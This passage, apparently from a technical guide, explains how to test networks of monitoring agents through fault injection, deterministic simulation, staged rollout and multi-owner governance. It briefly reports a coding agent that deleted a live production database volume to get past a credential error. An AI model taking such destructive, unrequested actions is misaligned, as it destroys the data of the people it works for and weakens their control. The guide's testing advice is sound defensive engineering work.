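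The Cassandra bug shows how such a failure develops. When a large cluster starts up, each node compares its list of members with the lists it receives. This work grows with the cube of the number of nodes, so doubling the cluster makes it take eight times as long. When it takes too long, status messages pile up, nodes pass on outdated information, and their neighbours mark live machines as dead. Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues found two related bugs that caused no such errors at 128 nodes but many at 256. Monitoring agents that exchange status messages in this way could raise hundreds of false alarms.

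Most of these bugs are in tasks that run only occasionally. Of the 55 bugs, 52 came from program loops that do more work as the system grows. Of those 52, 40 were in operations such as starting the cluster or adding and removing nodes, and 12 were in ordinary reading and writing. A week-long test on a stable network could miss most of them.

Stuardo and colleagues built ScaleCheck, a tool that can reproduce such bugs on one PC. It runs the processor-intensive calculations once and records their results and durations. In later runs, it replaces each calculation with a pause of the same length and returns the recorded result, so the nodes no longer compete for the processor. With this and other changes to the software, up to 512 nodes fitted on a 16-core PC. ScaleCheck reproduced ten known bugs and found four new ones.

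### Running a whole network under one clock

Deterministic simulation testing can force events to happen in rare orders. It runs the real code of every node inside one program that controls time, messages and failures.

1. The simulator keeps a list of future events, such as a message arriving or a node crashing, with a time for each.
2. It moves the simulated clock to the earliest event and runs the affected node's code.
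3. It adds any messages that the node sends to the list, with randomly chosen delays.
4. It checks the rules, for example that no two agents are changing the firewall, and returns to the second step.

All the random choices come from one starting number, called the seed. If a run breaks a rule, the developer can repeat it exactly with the same seed, add more logging and look for the cause.

The developers of the database FoundationDB run tens of thousands of these simulations every night, according to their *Simulation and Testing*. Because the clock is simulated, the program can skip quiet periods. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) reports that simulation produces within minutes situations that would take months to arise in normal use.

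TigerBeetle, also a database, checks every node as well as the whole system, because a majority of nodes can keep answering requests while the others are stuck. Monitoring needs the same check, because if 195 of 200 agents are working, alerts will keep arriving and the administrator may not notice that five sites have no protection.

A simulated clock provides no evidence about real speed. FoundationDB therefore has separate tests of performance and hardware failure.

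### Why hosted language models are hard to replay

Deterministic simulation requires code that always does the same thing in the same situation. Language models hosted on a provider's servers don't meet this condition, even when their temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero.

Answers vary because computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. On a typical computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the calculations. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines, which identified changing server load as the main reason for varying answers. An agent's verdict might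 therefore depend on how many requests other customers send at the same time.

A company that runs the model itself can avoid this. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a local model handling one request at a time, with a fixed seed, replayed exactly. Special software can also make batches repeatable, but the average slowdown was 34% in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). For hosted models, *Causal Agent Replay* instead measures how often the replayed agent chooses the same action.

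Another option is to record the answers. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) saves each answer with a fingerprint of the full request and returns it if the same request recurs. This can repeat an old run, but it helps little if the tester changes something. If a report arrives two seconds later, the request may contain a different time or an extra message, and no saved answer will match. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore requires an explicit rule for unmatched requests.

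*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) combines the two approaches by replaying some parts of a recorded run while the others run live with new code. In tests based on six recorded failures, with simulated model calls, the method rejected the faulty code and accepted the repaired code each time.

A tester can evaluate a network of monitoring agents in two stages. In the deterministic simulation, a simple program replaces the model and returns any permitted verdict after a random delay. This tests whether the surrounding software can handle whatever the model might do. The tester then runs the real model many times in a smaller network to measure how often it makes good decisions.

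### Choosing the sizes

The tester should begin with one agent, then add a second and a third. One agent gives the local result. Two agents can send each other messages and take conflicting actions. With three, one agent can receive contradictory reports from the other two, and a network partition can separate one agent from a majority.

Some designs need a larger minimum. Krum needs five nodes to tolerate one attacker, and a controller that requires three reports needs at least four agents to test what happens when one stays silent. A group of language models can also change its preferences as the group grows, as in the word game where the favourite reversed at six agents.

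After that, the tester can roughly double the size each time, for example 6, 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 nodes. Each test should include starting all the agents at once and adding and removing some while the others run. Besides errors, the tester should measure their likely causes, such as messages per agent, the age of the data and the time an agent needs to process a report. These measurements can show a problem developing before anything fails. When Stuardo and colleagues increased a cluster to 30 nodes, they could already see which lists in memory were growing, although the bugs had not appeared.

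Suppose the time to process one report consists of a fixed 20 milliseconds plus a part that grows with the cube of the number of nodes:

| Nodes | Time per report |
|---|---|
| 25 | 21 ms |
| 50 | 26 ms |
| 100 | 70 ms |
| 200 | 420 ms |

A tester who extrapolated linearly from results up to 50 nodes would expect processing a report to take about 59 milliseconds at 200 nodes, which is seven times too low. If each agent receives one report per second, it can still keep up at 200 nodes, but at about 270, each report takes a full second to process and a backlog begins. A company with 200 nodes that buys a competitor with 100 would pass that point without changing any code.

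To decide whether a trend is clear, the tester can use the results from smaller networks to predict each larger test before running it. If the predictions are right for two doublings of network size in a row, the tester can reasonably rely on the trend for one more doubling, but not for a network ten times as large. The largest test should also exceed the planned deployment, so the company knows how much room it has to grow.

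Trends in test results will not reveal fixed limits, such as the maximum number of connections or a provider's cap on model requests per minute. A network can run normally with 1,000 connections and fail at 1,001. The tester should list these limits and lower them for the test. If the connection limit is set to ten, connecting an eleventh agent will test whether the software handles the error.

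## Injecting delays, failures and conflicting actions

A test with healthy machines and fast links leaves out the conditions in which coordination is hardest. The tester therefore has to cause faults on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. Some faults exist only between nodes:

- **Delay:** a report arrives after another agent has already acted without it.
- **Loss:** a report never arrives, and the sender may not know.
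- **Reordering:** a command to release an address overtakes the earlier command to block it.
- **Clock difference:** two machines record different times for the same event.
- **Partition:** besides a complete split, there are partial partitions, in which two groups cannot reach each other but a third can reach both, and one-way partitions, which let messages through in only one direction.
- **Partial failure:** one agent stops or slows down while the others carry on.
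- **Conflicting actions:** two agents change the same resource, each for a good local reason.

### Telling a dead agent from a slow one

Suppose agents A and B can both restart the company's mail server, and A takes over if it receives no message from B for 30 seconds.

| Time | If B has crashed | If B is only slow | What A receives from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | B starts to prepare a restart | B starts to prepare a restart | A message that B will restart the server |
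| 2 s | B's machine loses power | B's processor becomes overloaded | Nothing |
| 30 s | B is still down | B is still preparing | Nothing |
| 31 s | A restarts the server, as it should | A restarts the server | Nothing |
| 40 s | Mail works again | B restarts the server a second time and disconnects everyone | Nothing, or a late message |

A has the same evidence in both cases until B's late message arrives, so better inference cannot help A tell them apart before then. A longer time-out would prevent some double restarts but leave the mail server down for longer after a real crash.

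Like false alarms, mistaken time-outs add up across a network. Suppose each agent sends a heartbeat (a short message to show that it is running) every 5 seconds, the network loses 1% of heartbeats at random, and the controller treats an agent as dead after three losses in a row. With one agent, the controller mistakes a running agent for a dead one about once every 58 days. With 200 agents, it does so three or four times a day. Waiting for five losses reduces this to about once in eight years across all 200 agents, but the controller then takes 25 seconds instead of 15 to detect a real crash. Real losses often come in bursts, so false detections will be more common than these figures.

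### The limits of agreement

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no protocol can guarantee that processes will agree on a yes-or-no value if even one of them may stop without warning. They assume that messages and calculations can take any length of time, and that processes have no synchronised clocks, cannot detect a crash and make no random choices. Their network is otherwise more reliable than a real one, because it eventually delivers every message correctly and exactly once.

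The proof constructs a run in which the processes never decide. It starts from a state where both outcomes are still possible. If one message to one process could determine the outcome, the others must still be able to decide without that process, because it might have crashed. Fischer and colleagues use this to show that some order of events delivers the message and still leaves both outcomes possible. Repeating this step forever gives the undecided run, in which every message arrives and no process crashes.

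Fischer and colleagues point out that agreement may still be achievable under realistic assumptions about timing, or if the protocol only has to finish with probability 1. They also give a protocol that works if a majority of processes are alive at the start and none dies later. A test that starts with one agent switched off is therefore much easier to pass than one that kills an agent halfway through a decision.

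Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, added failure detectors, components that keep a list of processes they suspect of having crashed. A detector may suspect a healthy process and later remove it from the list. Chandra and Toueg proved that agreement is possible if a majority of processes keep running and the detectors eventually meet two conditions:

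- **Completeness:** at least one working process permanently suspects each crashed process.
- **Accuracy:** no working process suspects one particular working process.

In practice, these conditions need to hold only long enough for the processes to decide. Time-outs can often achieve this if an agent gives a peer more time after each wrong suspicion. If the detectors keep making mistakes, a suitable protocol may never reach a decision, but its processes will never make different decisions.

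Testers should therefore score safety and progress separately. Two agents must never control the firewall at the same time, however long the delays. Failing to choose a new controller during a severe partition may be acceptable if the agents choose one soon after the network recovers.

### What partitions did to real systems

In *An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (2018), Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues studied 136 failures in 25 widely used systems, including databases, file systems and job schedulers. They took 88 from public bug reports and 16 from Jepsen, a project that tests distributed systems, and found the other 32 with their own testing tool, NEAT. They excluded failures that a crash could also cause.

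About 80% of the failures were catastrophic, meaning the system crashed or broke one of its guarantees, for example by losing data or giving two clients the same lock. The selection of failures probably raised this figure, because the researchers excluded minor bug reports and included NEAT's 32 failures, 30 of which were catastrophic. Without NEAT's failures, the share is 71%, based on the researchers' counts for each system.

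Users received no warning in 90% of cases, and in 21% the damage remained after the network recovered. For example, a new node that could not reach the others classified them as failed and formed its own cluster, and the two clusters stayed separate after the connection returned. A test that ends when the connection returns would not detect this lasting damage.

The failures were easy to cause. For 88% of them, the partition only had to isolate one node, and 83% needed at most three further events, such as a read or a write. Whenever a failure needed several events, their order mattered, but the partition came first in 84% of the sequences. Three nodes were enough to reproduce most of the failures, as in the earlier study of distributed failures.

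Partial partitions caused 29% of the failures. In one such failure, the program coordinating a job lost contact with the central scheduler but could still reach the worker machines. It finished the job, but the scheduler treated it as failed and ran the job again. A controller could order a second repair in the same way. Alkhatib, Udayashankar and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Network Partitioning*, later studied such failures in 13 systems and also attributed them mainly to design flaws.

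NEAT can create partitions by changing the firewall rules on each test machine, so the method needs no special equipment. A version for five monitoring agents might run as follows:

1. Find the agent that currently has the right to change the shared firewall.
2. Cut it off from two of the others, and leave the remaining two able to reach everyone.
3. Ask it to block an address at once, before any time-out ends.
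4. Wait long enough for the others to choose a replacement. If they do, ask the replacement to release the address.
5. Restore the links and wait for the agents to exchange their records.
6. Check that all the records match the firewall's rules, and that the firewall never accepted a command from an agent that had lost its right.

### Two outages caused by automation

In October 2025, a conflict between copies of one program disrupted Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the software that maintained DNS records for DynamoDB, a database service. DNS is the system that turns names into network addresses. A planning program produced lists of addresses, and three independent programs called Enactors applied them. The failure took five steps:

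1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, and then ran into long delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use.
5. The service's main name had no addresses left, and the inconsistent records prevented every Enactor from repairing them.

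A test would have needed two Enactors to show this fault. The tester could have triggered it by pausing one between its check and its update while the other finished and cleaned up. Both could have run on one machine, because the fault required only two agents and an unlucky order of events.

Health checks caused a second problem several hours later. AWS had put new servers into service before their network settings reached them, so the checks alternately failed and passed. In response, its load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, repeatedly removed and restored capacity. The extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered automatic failover (switching traffic away from a supposedly failed location), which took more capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this by disabling automatic failover.

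In a single-server test, removing the server after a failed check looks correct. A useful test would delay the network settings of many new servers at once and measure how much healthy capacity the checks remove.

Facebook's outage in October 2021 also involved a sensible local rule. *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage* (Facebook, 2021) reports that a maintenance command accidentally disconnected the network between the company's data centres. Its DNS servers were designed to stop announcing the routes that other networks use to reach them if they could not contact the data centres. Every DNS site lost contact at the same time, so they all stopped announcing their routes, and nobody could reach the servers even though they were still running.

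A contributor to NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, observed that the rule makes sense for one node but not for a whole fleet. In a single-node test, the disconnected site would have withdrawn its routes as intended, and the test would have passed. Disconnecting every site in a small test network would have exposed the fault. Facebook had practised losing a whole region, but never its entire global backbone.

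The recovery was also risky, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and restarting everything at once could have caused new crashes. Facebook's earlier drills had prepared its engineers to increase the load gradually.

Neither outage involved language-model agents, but companies now give such agents similar work. Google's *AI in SRE* describes operations agents that can check an incident's risk categories before applying a remedy. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) compares putting AI agents on call to automating a control system with some of the most complex software ever built.

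No company seems to have published a detailed account of a 2026 outage in which several autonomous operations agents interfered with each other. The nearest well-known case involved one coding agent at the software company PocketOS in April 2026. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*, which relies mainly on PocketOS's founder, reports that the agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential error during routine work in a test environment. It tried to fix the error by deleting a storage volume that held the company's live database, and the cloud provider did not ask for confirmation.

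This failure came from permissions and judgment, not a fault between nodes. A single-node test could have revealed it by giving the agent a failing task and access to a credential with overly broad permissions.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

A metastable failure starts with a temporary shock, and a feedback loop keeps it going after the shock ends. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework for such failures. Brooker (2021) quotes its main practical advice, which is to treat the feedback loop as the root cause, because many different triggers can start the same loop.

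The AWS outage included one of these loops. A program that managed physical servers needed DynamoDB to regularly renew its lease with each server. Many leases expired while the database was unavailable. When DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 a.m., the program had so many leases to restore that its attempts timed out before finishing, and each time-out added more work to the queue. The program remained stuck until engineers limited incoming work and began restarting its machines at 4:14 a.m. All the leases were restored by 5:28 a.m.

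Repeated requests can sustain the same kind of loop. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulate a server that can handle 35 requests per time step. Clients send 30 new requests per step and repeat each unanswered one every four steps.

If each step is one second, the server could represent a controller that receives reports from monitoring agents. If it stops for 2 seconds, 60 reports pile up. It can process 5 more reports a second than arrive, so it clears the queue in 12 seconds, and no agent waits long enough to resend a report.

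If the controller stops for 10 seconds, 300 reports and 240 repeats pile up. By then the agents are sending about 75 repeats a second as well as 30 new reports, so the queue grows by 70 a second. Within four seconds of restarting, at least half of the controller's work is repeats of reports it has already handled. It can then deal with at most 17 or 18 unanswered reports a second while 30 new ones arrive, so it never catches up.

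Each part would pass a test on its own, because the controller clears its queue under normal load and the agents correctly repeat unanswered reports. Farahbakhsh and colleagues define the fault as a cycle of parts that each recover alone but can push one another away from recovery. Agents can break this cycle by waiting longer before each successive repeat, or the controller can handle new reports before repeats, which avoids the added wait.

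Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports for metastable failures. Extra load from retries accounted for over half of the effects that kept the failures going, according to *Metastable failures in the wild* (2023), a summary of their study of the same name.

Some metastable failures look like endless switching instead of overload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe one at a large gaming platform, where a manager program put servers that missed heartbeats to sleep and woke replacements. After several servers crashed, the others became too busy to send heartbeats. The manager put them to sleep immediately, but their replacements took longer to start and were soon overloaded too. The cycle continued even after the crashed servers had recovered.

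Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that delays each sleep command by more than the wake-up time plus the heartbeat time-out. With a wake-up time of 60 seconds and a time-out of 10 seconds, the delay must exceed 70 seconds. They proved that this manager restores enough active servers after any temporary series of crashes. The proof assumes that overload ends as soon as enough servers are active, which would need to be tested in a real deployment.

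The tester can find such loops by applying a short surge, removing it, and measuring how long recovery takes. The tester then lengthens the surge until the system no longer recovers. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulators and emulated services to predict which conditions make a service vulnerable.

### A set of faults to inject

The amounts below are starting points. The tester should first run the same workload without faults, then inject one fault at a time, and keep measuring after each fault ends.

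| Fault | Injection | Expected behaviour | Measurement | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hold messages for 1, 10 and 60 seconds | Agents take each report's age into account | Age of reports when agents use them | The controller treats silence as good health |
| Loss | Drop 1%, then 20%, of messages | Agents resend at growing intervals | Messages sent per report delivered | Missing alerts or steadily growing traffic |
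| Reordering | Deliver a release command before the earlier block | The newer command wins | Final firewall rules | The address stays blocked |
| Clock difference | Set one clock five minutes ahead | One event produces one incident | Incidents per event | Duplicate incidents or rejected reports |
| Complete partition | Isolate the agent in charge | Never more than one agent in charge | Accepted commands, by sender | The firewall obeys two agents |
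| Partial partition | Separate A from B, but not from C | The agents settle on one leader | Changes of leader | Leadership keeps switching |
| One-way link | Let an agent send but not receive | Others stop giving it work | Unanswered requests | Its heartbeats keep it on the active list |
| Partial failure | Limit one agent to 5% of a processor | Others take over its work safely | Time until takeover, repeated actions | Work stops or happens twice |
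| Stale report | Deliver an alarm after the repair | The agent checks the current state first | Repairs to healthy machines | An unnecessary restart |
| Duplicate repair | Send two agents the same alarm together | One agent makes the repair | Repairs per fault | Two restarts |
| Restart together | Stop and start every agent at once | Load returns to normal | Requests per second, recovery time | Load stays high |
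| Shared health-check failure | Make the check fail on every node | Enough nodes stay in service | Share of nodes withdrawn | Every node withdraws |

To test for duplicate repairs, the tester should also force the most dangerous order of events by pausing one agent just after it decides to act and resuming it once the other agent has finished the repair.

### Building and testing guards

A lock gives one agent the exclusive right to change a resource. Locks usually expire so that a crashed agent does not block the others, but an expiring lock can fail when its holder is slow. Suppose agent B takes a 30-second lock on the firewall and then freezes for 40 seconds. Agent A takes the lock after it expires and changes the firewall rules, and then B resumes and overwrites A's changes.

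A version check can prevent this. The lock service gives B's lock the number 7 and A's the number 8. The firewall stores the highest number it has received and rejects any command with a lower one. A should register its number with the firewall before reading the current rules, so that B cannot change them after A has read them. The firewall must check the number each time it makes a change. AWS's Enactors checked only once, at the start of a long series of updates, so the result could be out of date before the updates finished.

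Limiting how many agents can act at once protects against many of them making the same mistake. After its outage, AWS announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks trigger failover. Such a limit is harder to enforce if agents cannot communicate. At Facebook, isolated sites could not check how many others had withdrawn. One solution is to issue permits in advance. If only two of ten sites have permits to withdraw, the other eight keep answering if all ten lose their connections. However, a site without a permit may give outdated answers when it alone has lost its connection.

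Guards are software too, and Facebook's failed. An audit tool should have stopped the command that disconnected its network, but a bug let the command through. Several tests can reveal such weaknesses:

- Switch the guard off in the test network and repeat the fault. If nothing goes wrong, the fault was not testing the guard.
- Freeze an agent between its check and its action for longer than its lock lasts, and confirm that the resource refuses the late command.
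- Make every agent request the same limited action at once. Then crash the agents that received permission, and check that others can eventually take their places.
- Send commands that the guard must refuse, including mistakes that an administrator might make.
- Feed the guard wrong data as well as cutting off its data. AWS's support site could bypass an account service that failed to respond, but during the outage the service returned invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate users.
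- Practise overriding the guard while the network is down. Facebook's engineers lost both their normal remote access and many of their internal tools, so they had to travel to the data centres.

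## Releasing in stages and across organisations

Once the agents and their guards pass the fault tests, the company can move them to the live network and widen their permissions in stages. The agents start in shadow mode, then advise staff, then act on a few nodes, and finally act on all nodes.

Few published systems can make changes themselves. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only gave advice, six could also gather evidence by themselves, and two could change something. Neither had results from a controlled comparison on a live service. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers network and cloud operations, found no system that could handle a broad range of problems from detection to repair.

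### Four stages of live use

| Stage | What it can newly reveal | Enter when | Stop when | Roll back by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | False alarms on real traffic, gaps in the data | The fault tests pass | An agent would have blocked a protected address | Switching the agents off |
| Advice only | Whether staff can check proposals in time | Staff can handle the number of alerts | Proposals wait too long | Returning to shadow mode |
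| Action on a few nodes | How users, attackers and other software react | Staff catch nearly all planted errors | One action does harm | Undoing recent actions and returning to advice |
| Wider release, in steps | Conflicting actions, total load | Acting nodes do better than similar nodes without action | One action does harm, or load passes its limit | Returning to the last size that worked |

In shadow mode, the tester can search the logs for actions that would have conflicted, such as two agents restarting the same server. But an agent that "blocks" a laptop will still receive traffic from it, because the block is only logged, and may then try something stronger as if the block had failed. So the tester should count only the first action in each incident, or filter out traffic that the block would have stopped.

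The advice stage tests the staff as much as the agents. If 40 agents each propose five actions an hour and each proposal takes a minute to check, the company needs more than three people checking full-time. Tired or trusting staff may approve everything. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) suggests mixing proposals known to be wrong into the queue and counting how many the staff catch. Careful checking can also hide faults. If two agents propose conflicting restarts and an administrator refuses one, the conflict won't occur until the administrator stops checking.

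In a canary release, the agents act on only a few nodes. A user blocked at this stage can phone the help desk, and an attacker can try another machine. To find out whether the agents help, the company has to compare the acting nodes with similar nodes where agents only advise. Zhao and colleagues grade evidence on the same principle, counting daily use as evidence that people use a system but only a controlled comparison as evidence that it improves results. At least two of the acting nodes should share a resource, such as a firewall, because otherwise the trial cannot reveal conflicts over it.

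Every stop rule needs a named person with the authority to apply it. Rollback also needs planning, because restoring an old configuration cannot reverse what an agent has already done outside its own software (Lonkar, 2026, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*). After a bad release, the company may have to lift blocks, withdraw reports that other agents have stored, and restore the history files. Staff should practise these steps before the company allows the agents to act.

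### What a quiet trial can rule out

If four nodes act for two weeks without an incident, the trial has covered 56 node-days. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/56, or 0.054 incidents per node-day. Across 40 nodes, that is about two incidents a day.

To support a claim of less than one incident a month across 40 nodes, the company needs 3,600 node-days without an incident. This takes 90 days if agents act on all 40 nodes, or almost two and a half years if they act on only four. Even then, the four-node trial could not reveal a fault that occurs only when ten agents act at once. A two-week trial may also miss the monthly payroll run.

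Waiting is therefore a poor way to find rare failures. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) recommend provoking such failures with hostile inputs and deliberate faults instead of running many simulations under normal conditions. The live trial is still worth running because it can reveal ordinary problems that nobody thought to simulate.

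### The 2025 guidance on staged tests

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published guidance in 2025 for systems in which one organisation controls every agent. It describes four stages: simple simulations, an isolated but realistic test environment, a limited pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. If one stage's results contradict those of an earlier stage, the tester should find out why before continuing.

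The guidance also asks whether each test is valid, meaning that it measures what the tester wants to know and supports the decision that depends on it. It distinguishes five kinds of validity, which for monitoring agents would raise these questions:

- **Content:** do the tests include backups, late-joining agents and slow attacks, as well as fast port scans?
- **Criterion:** do agents with better test scores also do better by a trusted standard, such as incidents that investigators later confirmed?
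- **Construct:** does the measurement capture the thing it is named after? Counting messages in which agents agree, for example, does not measure how well they coordinate.
- **External:** will the result hold at other sites and under real workloads?
- **Consequential:** what harm follows if the company relies on the result and it is wrong?

When a simulation is only a rough copy of the real system, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying its failure rate by a safety factor, which the tester has to choose by judgment. With a factor of five, a simulated rate of 1% becomes 5% for planning purposes. If a failure never occurred in the simulation, its simulated rate is zero, and multiplying leaves it at zero. The tester can avoid this by multiplying the upper bound on the failure rate instead. No failures in 300 runs gives an upper bound of 1%, and so a planning figure of 5%.

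### Variation between runs

Averages can hide unreliable behaviour. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that averages 87% accuracy because it does well on routine tasks, but fails unpredictably on difficult ones, where mistakes matter most. They recommend tracking variation as well as the mean.

Two versions of an agent might each be tested in ten runs on 40 nodes. The first makes one wrong block in every run, while the second makes ten in one run and none in the others. Both average one wrong block per run, but if staff can reverse only five at a time, the second version will overwhelm them.

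The argument is stronger than the experiment behind it. Boston and colleagues ran an unfinished auditing system 220 times on invented company documents, with planted errors in 100 of the runs. They measured variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean. One check, which showed that the system was reading every document as an invoice, produced about 46 findings per run and hardly varied (0.02). Two other checks together produced only 0.44 findings per run and varied much more (1.25).

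Variation did not separate the runs with planted errors from the clean ones, although Boston and colleagues had expected it to. The system's own faults were so basic that the planted errors made no visible difference. Another check reported missing documents exactly once in every run because of a fault in the simulator, not the system.

The figure of 1.25 is also not unusually high. Independent random events that average 0.44 per run would give about 1.5 on the same measure, because they are rare. The tester should therefore compare the measured variation with what chance alone would produce.

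In a network, this comparison reveals shared errors. If each of n nodes is wrong with probability p and the errors are independent, the number of wrong nodes per run has a variance of n × p × (1 − p). If the errors of any two nodes have correlation r, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)r times as large. For 40 nodes that are each wrong 2% of the time, the variance would be 0.78 if errors were independent. If the measured variance is 6.9, it is 8.8 times as large, so r = (8.8 − 1)/39 = 0.2.

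Dividing the number of observations by the same factor gives the effective sample size. Ten runs on 40 nodes give 400 observations, but with a correlation of 0.2 they are equivalent to only 400/8.8, or about 45, independent ones. A tester who saw no errors and treated all 400 as independent could claim an error rate below 0.75%, when the data supports a limit of only about 6%. Adding runs helps far more than adding nodes, and it also improves the estimate of r, which is imprecise with only ten runs.

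### Retesting after a change

An agent with a new prompt or a new tool is effectively a different agent, according to the 2025 guidance, so earlier results may not apply to it. If the tester uses a language model to score the agents' messages, that model needs checking against human scorers again after a meaningful change. How far back the company has to go depends on the change:

- A new model or prompt sends the agents back to the single-node tests, and then through the network tests.
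- A new alarm threshold requires new tests of the rule that combines reports, because the best threshold for one agent depends on the others.
- A change in which data the agents receive sends them back to shadow mode, where gaps in the data do no harm.
- A new member organisation requires new joint tests, even if its agents run familiar software.

Lonkar proposes stricter rules for agents that change their own prompts, memory or tools. The company would freeze the changed version, test it on data not used to make the change, and then try it on a few nodes before keeping it. If the developer uses the test results to improve that version, the improved version would need testing on fresh data.

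Lonkar compares each version with a fixed reference as well as with the version before it. If the company accepted any update that lowered detection by no more than one percentage point, six updates could take detection from 95% to 89%, and each would pass a comparison with its predecessor. Comparing the latest version with the fixed reference would show the full six-point loss.

These rules are demanding for an agent that learns every day, and Lonkar has not tried them on a real one. A practical compromise is to let a monitoring agent use its history to change a few settings within a range that the tester has already covered. For instance, the 2025 prototype could adjust its recording time between 10 and 60 seconds without a new test.

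### When no party controls every agent

A company that owns every agent can order a retest whenever it likes, but when ownership is split, the company may not know that another owner has changed something. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues, also from the Gradient Institute, sort deployments by how much control the owners share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations follow agreed rules and each controls only its own agents. In an open environment, agents encounter unfamiliar agents and there is no common authority.

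| Question | One owner | Several owners with agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can test all the agents together? | The owner | The owners jointly | Nobody |
| Who has the records? | The owner | Each owner has its own part | Each owner, with no duty to share |
| Who can stop an agent? | The owner | Its owner, while the shared service can cut it off | Its owner, who may be unknown |
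| Who announces a model update? | The owner | Each owner, if the rules require it | Nobody has to |

A company may not notice that its network contains an agent it does not control, for example when a supplier starts using one to maintain the company's machines.

The report suggests that the owners' agreement should require joint tests, and that the owners should share a test environment and its results. Without such an agreement, a company can build stand-ins for the other owners' agents and test against those. This gives weaker evidence, because the stand-ins are based on the company's assumptions about how the other agents behave.

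Each organisation can sign its agents' records with a cryptographic key and add them to a shared log that reveals tampering. A signature shows that the organisation vouched for a record, but not that the recorded event happened. The organisations also need to identify agents and define terms in the same way, since "critical" might mean a threat to patients at a hospital but a full disk at a university.

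In a federated deployment, no owner can switch off another organisation's agent. The operator of the shared service can limit an agent's messages, disconnect it or pause the service for everyone, but a disconnected agent may keep acting inside its owner's network. To the other participants, the disconnection looks like a network partition, so the owners should test it as one.

An agreement can require members to disclose which models they use. The same clause should require notice of updates, because one member's new model can invalidate joint results that all members rely on. Some members will depend on a supplier that updates its model with little warning.

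The report also proposes that members report incidents to each other, agree in advance how to respond to a data leak, and monitor for patterns that no single member can detect. It bases these proposals on existing research and interviews with companies, and does not test them. In mid-2026, the companies interviewed rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, so there was little practical experience to draw on. But there are early signs of demand. In a 2025 trial by Swift, which runs a payment messaging network, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

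According to the report, a company has two options in an open environment. It can restrict its agents to a narrow set of harmless actions and treat every other agent as hostile, or it can deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. The first option is much safer today for a monitoring agent that can block addresses, because the services needed to verify unfamiliar agents barely exist. Test results also become outdated quickly in an open environment, since other agents keep arriving and adapting.

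Australia's government commissioned the report. Its summary page, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), says that none of the failures is entirely new, but that agents make them faster and larger and leave people less time to intervene.

Even when one owner runs all the agents, there are no standard methods for testing the whole system, and the cost of repeated runs rises quickly with the number of agents. Companies also rarely publish the failures they catch internally, which would be the most useful ones to learn from. Federations lack test environments where several owners' agents can interact for long periods, and different suppliers' identity systems may not work together. In open environments, nobody can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, and an operator that tried might not have legal protection for the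 disruption it caused.

### A plan for 40 nodes and three owners

A hospital has 20 nodes, a university has 12 and a laboratory company has 8. Each node runs a monitoring agent that can block an address on that node for an hour. An agent that blocks an address also reports it to the other agents and to a controller, which the university runs. If agents from two organisations report the same address, the controller puts it on a shared list and all 40 nodes block it.

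Each test in the table begins only after the previous one passes. The pass marks support the claims with 95% confidence.

| Claim | Test conditions | Size | Runs | Pass mark | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent misses under 5% of attacks | Different attacks, other agents off | Each of 40 nodes alone | 100 attacks per node | At most 1 miss per node | A failing node stays out of later tests |
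| An agent wrongly blocks under 2% of harmless services | Different services, other agents off | Each of 40 nodes alone | 1,000 services per node | At most 10 wrong blocks per node | Repair and restart if an agent blocks a protected address |
| The shared list blocks a harmless service in under 10% of exercises | Joint test network, messages on, one harmless service contacts every node | 40 nodes, three owners | 60 exercises | At most 1 failure | No live use after 2 failures, but finish all 60 to find the causes |
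| A stop order works within 60 seconds over 95% of the time | Owners give the order in turn, sometimes with a link cut | 40 nodes, three owners | 60 orders | No failures | No live use after 1 failure |
| False alerts average under 10 a day | Shadow mode on live traffic | 40 nodes | 30 days | Upper limit on the daily average is below 10 | Pause if an owner's data is missing for an hour |
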